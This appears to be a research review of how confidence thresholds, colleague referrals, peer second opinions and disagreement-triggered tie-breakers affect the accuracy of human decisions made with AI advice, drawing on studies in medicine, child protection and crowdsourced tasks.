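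| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores replaced by the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Replacing bad scores with the message removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although each clinician had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possible explanation is that diagnoses with visible scores came to mind more easily.

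The comparison with no AI is weaker evidence because clinicians always saw those three patients first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference. The comparison between the two AI groups was randomised, and clinicians missed almost the same share of treatments whether they saw a wrong score or the message. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real threshold would hide many more correct scores and leave many wrong ones visible, so the table doesn't show how well a threshold would perform.

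Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This was an exploratory comparison, and the experienced clinicians also differed in age, gender and profession.

Bondi and colleagues asked one question per photograph, so when the AI deferred, participants had nothing else on the screen to rely on. In the hospital cases, clinicians saw a blank next to other scores. Users are most likely to misread a blank as a "no" when a system assesses several conditions and withholds advice below its lower threshold. A referral prompt leaves the advice visible, so users should be less likely to mistake the prompt for a "no", but they may follow bad advice.

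### Expressing doubt in words

A system can also hedge its answer instead of withholding it. According to the literature review in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made users less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but it did not make them more accurate. Such hedging discourages people from following correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

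Showing doubt about an answer is more useful if it leads people to check the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people who made decisions with a language model's help, participants often treated displayed uncertainty as a cue to verify. Some complained that they did not understand where the numbers came from, or that the numbers did not match the quality of the answers. Others trusted the AI and checked nothing. A prompt to consult someone has an advantage over a number alone, because it gives users a specific way to act on their doubt.

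Encouraging users to think critically may improve their decisions even without a threshold. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. If a threshold message improves decisions, it might therefore do so just by reminding users to think, whether or not it appears in the right cases.

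### Does the absence of a prompt reassure users wrongly?

Users who know that a system flags doubtful cases may conclude that unflagged ones are safe. That is reasonable on average, but it could lead them to miss errors in high-confidence advice that they would have caught if they had stayed alert.

The evidence for false reassurance is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each statement, whether they clicked a search link and whether they reported using an outside source. People made less effort when the AI's estimate was close to 0% or 100%, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own judgments. They still gave confident estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. These people were at greater risk of rejecting a confident estimate that was right than of trusting one that was wrong.

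Professionals often let wrong advice stand. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33–48% of cases. But those figures don't show how much of the failure was due to the lack of a warning rather than to wrong advice in general.

Suppose that, without any prompts, doctors would catch 40% of the eye program's errors both inside and outside the zone. If prompts raised this share to 60% inside the zone, doctors would catch about four more of the 22 errors there. But if seeing no prompt lowered the share to 22% outside the zone, they would miss about four more of the 25 errors there, cancelling the gain. Evaluators who checked only the prompted cases would conclude that the prompts had worked.

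To measure false reassurance, researchers would have to show two groups the same wrong, unflagged advice and tell only one group that the system flags doubtful cases. None of these experiments did this. Until someone does, it would be sensible to tell users how many errors to expect when no prompt appears.

### Do users notice when they need help?

A threshold is useful mainly when users wouldn't otherwise seek the help they need. Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI advice can weaken the doubt that would normally lead them to ask.

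*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to an AI. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

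| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, with AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| On request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

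People almost stopped declining when AI advice was available, whether they had to request it or saw it automatically. They were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They requested advice less often, and in the experiment with confidence ratings, their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. This was still well below the 33% accuracy of people who had the same stakes but no AI.

The confidence ratings may explain why so few declined. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with money at stake reported an average confidence of 38% without AI and 74% with it. The advice had replaced justified doubt with enough confidence to make answering seem worthwhile, although participants were right only 17% of the time.

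Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer questions about films but gave them no one to consult. Declining to answer is different from asking a colleague about a patient, but a person who feels no doubt has little reason to do either. The AI was also chosen for its errors, so the results do not show how often a good adviser would suppress useful doubt.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Participants had first read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten.

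Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was always wrong on the last ten, so participants were still following it about 42% of the time. The picture of the sound waves also did not match the sound in those recordings, which was an extra warning sign. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked about changes.

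Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This common remedy for over-reliance did not help. On the last ten recordings, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues required an initial answer on every case, whereas an earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues found that asking for one helped only on cases where the user was more likely than the AI to be right.

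In the group that judged first, people's unaided answers remained about as accurate throughout, but they became less sure of them. They began to lose confidence in themselves before they began to lose trust in the AI. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as evidence against themselves. Someone in that position might welcome a colleague's opinion or might give in to the AI. The trial could not show which, because participants had nobody to consult.

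Both studies support giving users an outside signal that they need help. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators, along with monitoring by hospitals and manufacturers. A confidence threshold would provide such a signal only if the AI's confidence score fell when it failed. Otherwise, users who relied on prompts might be even slower to notice the failure.

In two user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues, decisions could improve when a learned rule, instead of the user, chose when to show a machine's prediction. The advantage varied between tasks.

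### Ignored prompts and alert fatigue

Users can also dismiss a prompt, as doctors often did in the screening trials described earlier. One cause of low response is alert fatigue. The editorial *Artificial intelligence in human physiology* explains that too many alerts, or frequent inaccurate ones, can desensitise staff, who then overlook the alerts that matter.

Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, estimates that physicians ignore 90–96% of clinical decision-support alerts. This estimate calls for caution because the company has a commercial interest in the problem and the figure covers alerts in general, not prompts to consult a colleague. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. With one tool Censinet mentions, doctors had to go through 109 alerts to find one patient who needed intervention. Such alerts are worth reading only if missing that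 patient is more than 109 times as bad as one interruption.

Referral prompts can be much better targeted, since about one in four cases in the eye program's zone was an error. But they would have appeared at more than one in five examinations, and following one means talking to another person, which takes more effort than closing a window.

The best thresholds stay the same if users ignore prompts at random, but a narrower zone can be better if fatigue makes users ignore a larger share of prompts when there are more of them. In the made-up hospital data used earlier to fit thresholds, a zone from 0.20 to 0.50 produced 180 prompts and reduced the expected loss by about 260, while a zone from 0.10 to 0.65 produced 400 prompts and reduced it by about 360. If users respond to 80% of prompts in the narrower zone, the wider zone is better only if they respond to more than about 58% of its prompts.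 A hospital can find out whether they do by starting with a narrow zone and recording the response rate as it widens the zone.

Another possible remedy is to let users ask for help themselves, since people seem more willing to follow advice they have requested. A hospital could replace the automatic prompt with a button for contacting a colleague. But the film experiments suggest that people who already have a confident answer may see no reason to press it. As a compromise, the hospital could show the prompt automatically and let the user choose which colleague to ask and what to ask them. This might make users more willing to listen to the advice, though none of these studies tested it.

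## Does a colleague's opinion improve a decision already advised by AI?

A user who follows the prompt has two opinions to weigh, the AI's and the peer's. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how people combine them, from three preregistered experiments. The 1,280 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. No threshold decided when they saw a peer's opinion, so the experiments test only how people use that opinion once they have it.

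### Opinions on every case

Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI also judged every review and was right on 15. Beforehand, 34 other crowd workers had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues chose nine of these workers as peers: the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed with it about half the time, and the three who agreed least often.

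In the first experiment, 428 participants saw either the AI's answer alone or the AI's answer plus one peer's on every review. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the AI-only group in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
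| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

(The peers' accuracy follows from how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.)

Participants who saw peers' answers followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. With the high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not change significantly, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews. A 12-point gain on those reviews adds 3 points to overall accuracy, while a 6-point loss on the rest takes away about 4.5.

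The second experiment, with 516 participants, used the same peers' answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and accuracy fell significantly in two. All the second opinions came from people, so this result doesn't show that a second AI could replace a colleague, since a real AI might make different mistakes.

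### Why disagreement misled people

When a peer disagreed with the AI, people followed the AI less often, by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. According to a model that Lu and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, a typical participant followed the AI's right answers 87% of the time without a peer and 67% of the time when a high-agreement peer disagreed. For the AI's wrong answers, the figures were 79% and 55%. A peer's agreement with the AI did not make participants follow it more often.

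Most disagreement also came at the wrong time. Over 20 reviews, the peers disagreed with the AI about this often:

| Peers | Disagreed when the AI was right | Disagreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 2.7 reviews | 2.0 reviews |
| Medium agreement | 7.3 reviews | 2.7 reviews |
| Low agreement | 10.3 reviews | 3.7 reviews |

The AI was right 57% of the time even when a high-agreement peer disagreed with it. A participant with no opinion of their own about the review would have done best to follow the AI every time, since it was more accurate than any of the three groups of peers. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy did not improve, and these experiments are weak evidence against consulting a colleague who is more accurate than the AI.

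The high-agreement peers disagreed with 18% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If those rates held at every level of AI accuracy, a disagreeing peer would be right only 11% of the time on cases where the AI is 95% accurate, but 69% of the time on cases where it is 50% accurate. These figures support being selective about when to consult. A good threshold would prompt users to consult someone only on the less certain cases, which would spare them most of the mistaken disagreement.

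However, referring cases to peers may help only when the AI is very uncertain. If peers' opinions always reduced over-reliance by 12 points and increased under-reliance by 6, they would improve accuracy only where the AI was right less than 66% of the time. The eye program is right 75% of the time in its zone, so a clinic using it would need better peers than these, or users who can better tell when a peer is right. Lu and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence score to decide when to show a second opinion, but they did not test this.

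### Letting users ask

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could click a button to see a peer's answer. Only 34% of those with high-agreement peers and 39% of those with low-agreement peers ever clicked it. Among all participants who had the button, under-reliance rose (*d* = 0.12 and 0.16), while over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly.

The results were more encouraging for people who used the button. Lu and colleagues paired each of them with a similar participant who had no button. Among the 31 pairs with high-agreement peers, over-reliance was 47% for those who used the button and 61% for their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% and 69% respectively, which was not a significant difference. Always following the AI would have achieved 75%. Among the 44 pairs with low-agreement peers, those who used the button had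 lower over-reliance but higher under-reliance than their matches.

This comparison was exploratory, and the matching covered only recorded traits such as age, education and the score on a short reasoning test. People who ask for a second opinion may also differ from those who don't in how much they doubt the AI. Under-reliance rose across the whole group with access to high-agreement peers but did not clearly rise among those who consulted them, so some of the rise may have come from people who never saw a peer's answer. The offer of a second opinion might have made them doubt the AI, or the groups might have differed by chance.

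The users who asked were barely better than chance at choosing when to ask. About 27% of their requests were for reviews on which the AI was wrong, compared with 25% of all reviews. The eye program's zone was much better at picking out errors, which made up 25% of the cases inside it, compared with 11% of all cases. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that a threshold could direct consultations better than users' own doubt does.

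Participants spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each review of 280 to 300 words, so most can't have read them properly. Professionals may have a better sense of when they need help. The peers were strangers who gave a one-word answer, whereas a doctor can question a colleague and knows how good that colleague's judgment usually is. The main statistical tests also treated each participant's 20 decisions as independent, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

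### Whom to ask

A prompt could also name a particular colleague to consult. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes recommending the expert most likely to disagree with the AI, so that users can examine its advice critically. The paper describes two methods of finding that expert.

The simpler method trains a separate model on each expert's past judgments. If the AI recommends acting, the system picks the expert whose model gives the lowest probability of a "yes". If the AI recommends against acting, it picks the expert with the highest. This method needs many past judgments from each expert.

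The other method uses a single model trained on everyone's judgments. It estimates how the model's prediction for the current case would change if one expert's past judgments counted slightly more in training. If expert *i*'s judgments have weight 1 + ε and all others have weight 1, the influence of expert *i* on case *x* is

∂P(yes | *x*)/∂ε at ε = 0.

The system picks the expert whose influence most opposes the AI's answer, which means the most negative influence for a yes and the most positive for a no. If no expert's influence opposes the answer, the system can recommend no consultation, so the method can help decide when to ask as well as whom.

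De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 sets of data from digital colposcopies, a magnified examination of the cervix. Six physicians had rated the quality of each set, and they disagreed on 66% of the sets. In 72% of those cases, the influence method picked a physician who disagreed with the AI, compared with 64% for the separate models. It also spread the requests more evenly among the physicians, which would help avoid overloading one person. The dataset was small, and no user received a recommendation or made a decision during the test.

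Choosing a peer because they are likely to disagree with the AI has a problem. If the method worked perfectly, it would always find someone who says no when the AI says yes. That peer would say no whether the AI was right or wrong, so their answer would be no evidence against the advice. Simply following such a peer, or one who guesses, can never be worth the effort of asking.

The benefit has to come from the colleague's reasons. Users who don't know how the system chose the colleague may treat the disagreement itself as evidence, as participants in the film-review experiments seem to have done. A hospital using this method should tell users why the system picked the colleague and ask the colleague to explain their view. It could instead recommend the colleague with the best record on similar cases, whose opinion would be useful even without an explanation. That would require knowing the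 right answers to enough past cases, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues' methods need only the experts' judgments.

### Should the peer see the AI's advice first?

The peers in the film-review experiments never saw the AI's answers. In a hospital, a doctor who consults a colleague might well mention the AI's recommendation first, which could influence the colleague's opinion.

A made-up example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose an AI is right on 150 of the 200 cases in its referral zone. A peer who judges a case independently is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. A peer who sees the AI's advice first repeats it half the time.

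| | Peer judges independently | Peer sees the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, peer agrees | 120 | 135 |
| AI right, peer disagrees | 30 | 15 |
| AI wrong, peer agrees | 10 | 30 |
| AI wrong, peer disagrees | 40 | 20 |

A user who follows the independent peer makes 160 right decisions, ten more than by following the AI. Following the peer who sees the advice first gives 155, only half the gain. Agreement also becomes less informative. The AI's advice is right 92% of the time when an independent peer agrees with it, but 82% of the time when the peer who agrees has already seen it. A user who doesn't realise this will be too confident in wrong advice that the peer repeats.

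Experiments on groups are consistent with this concern. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 crowd workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The workers saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that American courts have used. Some decided alone, while others discussed each case in an online chat with one or two people who had seen the same prediction, and each group had to agree on an answer.

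| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Were right overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Groups relied on the AI more, while the film-review participants relied on it less when they saw an independent peer's answer. In the chat logs, people sometimes used the AI's prediction as a starting point or to settle a disagreement, which may be one reason groups relied on it more. The two studies also differed in their tasks and in whether people had to agree, so independence may not fully explain the different results.

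Relying more on the AI would improve decisions if its advice were accurate enough. If the AI had been right 75% of the time and the same rates had applied, groups would have been right on 65% of cases and individuals on 59%. But anyone who always followed the AI would have been right on 75%, without taking up a colleague's time. Consulting a colleague is a poor way to catch the AI's errors if it mainly makes people more willing to follow the AI.

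Discussion also reduced the racial gap in accuracy in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were only 2 points less accurate.

In a small experiment on the order of discussion and advice, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*) gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 students, who worked either alone or in groups of four. A simulated AI answered 13 of the puzzles correctly. Groups that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's were misled by it less often but were more likely to reject its correct answers. Their final accuracy was 75%, compared with 79% for groups that saw the advice before they talked and 69% for individuals with AI.

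The 4-point gap between the two orders means little because there were only a handful of groups. The groups that talked first also started out less accurate and had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two minutes to discuss it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which clinicians used an AI as either a first or second opinion, the order made no significant difference to their diagnostic scores.

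The evidence on order is thus inconclusive, but it would take little effort to have the peer give a brief opinion before learning what the AI recommended. The user and the peer could then discuss the advice together. The peer's independent opinion could also break a tie between the user and the AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy.

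### Agreement and the pressure to conform

Agreement between advisers can be very persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw the AIs' answers and explanations and could revise their own answers.

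People made better decisions with advice from three AIs than from one on the income task (73.7% right, compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. With five AIs, their decisions were not significantly better than with one on any task. Their decisions depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed. The table shows how often people in the three-AI group kept a right answer when most of the AIs were wrong.

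| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

People were far more likely to stand by a right answer when one AI agreed with them. But they were also less likely to correct a wrong answer when one AI disagreed with two that were right. Following a unanimous panel often made sense, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. Some participants said they treated the majority as a sign of the right answer, and others felt pressure. One wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

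When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on any of the three tasks, and participants became less confident on two of them. A user with one AI and one peer faces an even split whenever the two disagree. A bare "yes" from one and "no" from the other may confuse the user, which is another reason for the peer to explain their view.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested only AI advisers. Giving some of them human faces, names and a conversational style had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. A real colleague could exert more pressure, especially a senior one the user will see again the next day. If that colleague has only repeated the AI's advice, the user may give up a right answer because two advisers seem to agree.

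### Professionals who decide together

The strongest evidence from professionals comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, predicting the child's risk of ending up in foster care. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to disregard it.

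Children whose cases were reviewed by teams with access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The improvement was concentrated in more complex reports, including those that workers said they were unsure about. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to shift their attention to information it did not capture, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

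Like Chiang and colleagues' groups, these teams shared the AI's advice, but they also had information the algorithm lacked and experience in using it. Colleagues may therefore add more in real work than strangers do in an online chat. But teams made every decision in the trial, with or without the score, so the improvement measures the value of giving AI advice to a group. Measuring the value of adding a colleague would have required some workers to decide alone with the same score.

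## Should disagreement trigger the referral instead of low confidence?

A system can also prompt a consultation whenever the user and the AI disagree, however confident the AI is. This trigger can catch a confident error if the user gets the case right, and it works even when the AI's confidence scores are useless. It depends on an actual disagreement about the case, unlike the predicted disagreement between experts discussed earlier.

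### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses disagreement as the trigger. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision. At least one human therefore supports every decision, and nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI.

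Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and they all err independently. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: *ha*
- The first person and the tie-breaker are right and the AI is wrong: *h*²(1 − *a*)
- The AI and the tie-breaker are right and the first person is wrong: *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The tree's accuracy is the sum of the three probabilities. If people are right 70% of the time (*h* = 0.7) and the AI 80% (*a* = 0.8), the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826. The first person and the AI disagree with probability *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*, so 38% of cases here need a tie-breaker. A majority vote of three people would be right only 78.4% of the time and would take an average of 2.42 human judgments per case, compared with 1.38 for the tree.

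In the tree, the two people overrule the AI only when both oppose it, so the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. In the example, two people who agree are right 84% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time alone would be right only 86.8% of the time in the tree.

Shared errors reduce the benefit. Berger and colleagues measure them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the AI and the tie-breaker each have a kappa of 0.3 with the first person, the tree's accuracy is 77% by their formula for correlated judgments, below the AI's 80%. The first person and the AI are wrong together in 12% of cases instead of 6%, and those cases never reach a tie-breaker because the two agree.

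They also applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28–44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. In five of them, people's judgments were more correlated with each other than with the AI's, which makes a second person less useful as an independent check.

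If one kind of error is more harmful, a hospital can still adjust the tree by changing the cut-off for the AI's score. If the cut-off is so low that the AI always answers yes, one person's yes is enough for a positive decision. If it is so high that the AI always answers no, both people must say yes. Intermediate cut-offs give intermediate trade-offs between misses and false positives.

### Does the tree beat AI advice?

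*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the decision. It uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that include diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the colon and spotting false headlines. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled gain was 4.45 points. The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from 20% to 49%. (The main results give the lower figure as 22%, but a table lists 20% for expert endoscopists.)

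The gain came from cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Tie-breakers gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| Advised users gave the right answer | 34% | 80% |

Advised users mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right, which protected them from wrong advice but made them reject a lot of correct advice. When the AI was right, tie-breakers backed it about twice as often as advised users did, but they repeated its mistake in more than half of the disputes where it was wrong. By these averages, in the 34 disputes per 100 cases, tie-breakers would be right in about 21 and advised users in about 18.

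However, following the AI in every dispute would also have been right in about 21. On accuracy alone, these averages give little reason to add a tie-breaker if users can learn to accept more advice. The stronger reason for using the tree is that it ensures a human supports every decision, without depending on how well people respond to advice.

*Beyond AI advice* separates two reasons why advised users did worse. One is their ability to tell right advice from wrong advice,

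*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Users accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.43. The other reason is a general reluctance to accept advice, even though the AI was right in most disputes. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't reliably solve either problem. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

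The tree also depends on a reasonably accurate AI. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised users when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If these differences held elsewhere, the tree would outperform advised users only where the AI was right on more than 53% of cases. The eye program was right on 75% of cases in its referral zone, but the wildlife AI described earlier was right on only about 58% of the photographs it deferred. A tree used only on the hardest cases could therefore lose most of its advantage.

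All these results come from recombining recorded judgments. The researchers took pairs of people who had judged the same case without AI, added the AI's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. Nobody served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know the case was disputed and might examine it more carefully or guess which answer came from the AI. First judges might also take less care if they knew an AI would check their work.

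The tree also uses a second person in up to half of cases, while the advised user works alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. A fairer comparison would let the advised user consult a colleague equally often. The figures for advised users are also uncertain, because different people worked with and without AI in four of the ten datasets, and the researchers had to infer how often users accepted advice they disagreed with. They counted acceptance as zero wherever the calculation gave an impossible value, which may understate how often users accepted such advice.

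The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In the six datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers divided them into three groups by their unaided accuracy. The tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the top group, depending on the first person's group, but 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker came from the bottom group. The researchers suggest reserving senior staff for disputes. Part of the difference may come from the method itself, because they seem to have ranked people using the same judgments that they then recombined.

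### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue for a similar trigger on grounds of responsibility. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons, and the doctor in charge can use those reasons to justify the final diagnosis. An AI cannot exchange reasons in this way. Tools that explain its output do not solve the problem, they argue, because doctors have to read their own assumptions into the explanation. A doctor who disagrees with an AI therefore cannot responsibly dismiss its diagnosis or justify adopting it.

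Under a proposed "rule of disagreement", a doctor must get a second opinion from another physician whenever the AI contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. If the AI confirms it, the doctor need not do anything more. In an analogy used to support the rule, the AI is like a respected colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. The doctor in charge could not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

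The rule requires the doctor to make a diagnosis before consulting the AI. Kempt and Nagel admit that some doctors may ask the AI first, that the rule gives up some of the AI's speed, and that it does not suit places without doctors. The rule would still be justified if following the AI in every dispute were just as accurate as following the rule, because its purpose is to ensure that someone can answer for the decision.

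Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that if an unexplained disagreement between a doctor and an AI calls for a second doctor, so does an unexplained agreement. The doctor and the AI may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the doctor cannot find out which. If both agreement and disagreement called for a referral, every case would need a second doctor and the AI would save no time.

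The objection is right that agreement between the person and the AI doesn't prove their answer correct, but agreement and disagreement can still call for different responses. In the first worked example, an answer they share is right 90% of the time, but when they disagree, the person is right only 37% of the time. A second physician is therefore much more likely to improve the decision when the person and the AI disagree. The objection is stronger when the two tend to make the same errors. With a kappa of 0.3, an answer they share is right only 84% of the time.

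A later paper questions whether any one rule can cover all disagreements. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. They consider three standard responses:

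- **Deference** means following the AI, which may not know how the patient looks or that the patient fears another bleed.
- **Overruling** means following the doctor, which wastes whatever the AI noticed. Guidelines that demand this power rarely specify when to use it.
- **A second opinion** takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor might propose yet another treatment.

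Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. If the AI was given only the scan, the doctor can weigh its advice against the rest of the evidence. If the doctor and the AI have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently, the doctor might choose a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. If the disagreement is over values, the patient's priorities matter. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement.

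Their objection about delay is easy to accommodate because the threshold formulas already include delay in the burden of consulting. The point about kinds of disagreement is harder to answer. The data on the tree come from yes-or-no questions with known answers, where a tie-breaker can be right or wrong. METHAD's ethical cases often depend on values, and a third vote does not settle whether a child's suffering outweighs the parents' wishes. For such cases, a prompt could ask the user to state what the disagreement is about before choosing whom to consult. That person might be the patient instead of a colleague.

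### Which trigger uses the peers' time better?

We can compare the triggers using the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 cases. The AI is right on 95% of the 600 cases outside the referral zone and 70% of the 400 inside it. Suppose that users and peers are each right on 70% of the cases in each group, and that the errors of the user, the peer and the AI are independent. If the hospital consults a peer, it follows the majority of the user, the AI and the peer. Otherwise, it follows the AI.

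| When a peer joins | Consultations | AI errors that reach a peer | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| AI has low confidence | 400 | 120 | 884 |
| User and AI disagree | 360 | 105 | 847 |
| Either | 592 | 141 | 847 |
| Both | 168 | 84 | 884 |

The low-confidence trigger prompts 232 consultations that cannot change the outcome, because the user and the AI already agree and one peer cannot outvote them. The disagreement trigger avoids these but adds 192 consultations in cases where the AI is confident. The AI is right in 171 of those cases, and two people who are each right 70% of the time outvote it too often. Requiring both low confidence and disagreement gives the same accuracy as low confidence alone, with fewer than half the consultations.

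This result assumes that users who disagree with a confident AI accept its answer. If they accepted right and wrong advice at the rates found in the ten datasets (34% and 20%), they would be right in about 75 of the 192 confident disputes, while tie-breakers would be right in 134. Requiring both disagreement and low confidence would then give a total accuracy of about 79%, below the 84.7% for disagreement alone. Leaving out the tie-breaker would make sense only if users accepted the AI's answer in at least about three-quarters of confident disputes. The better trigger therefore depends on how often users accept the AI's answer, which a hospital can measure.

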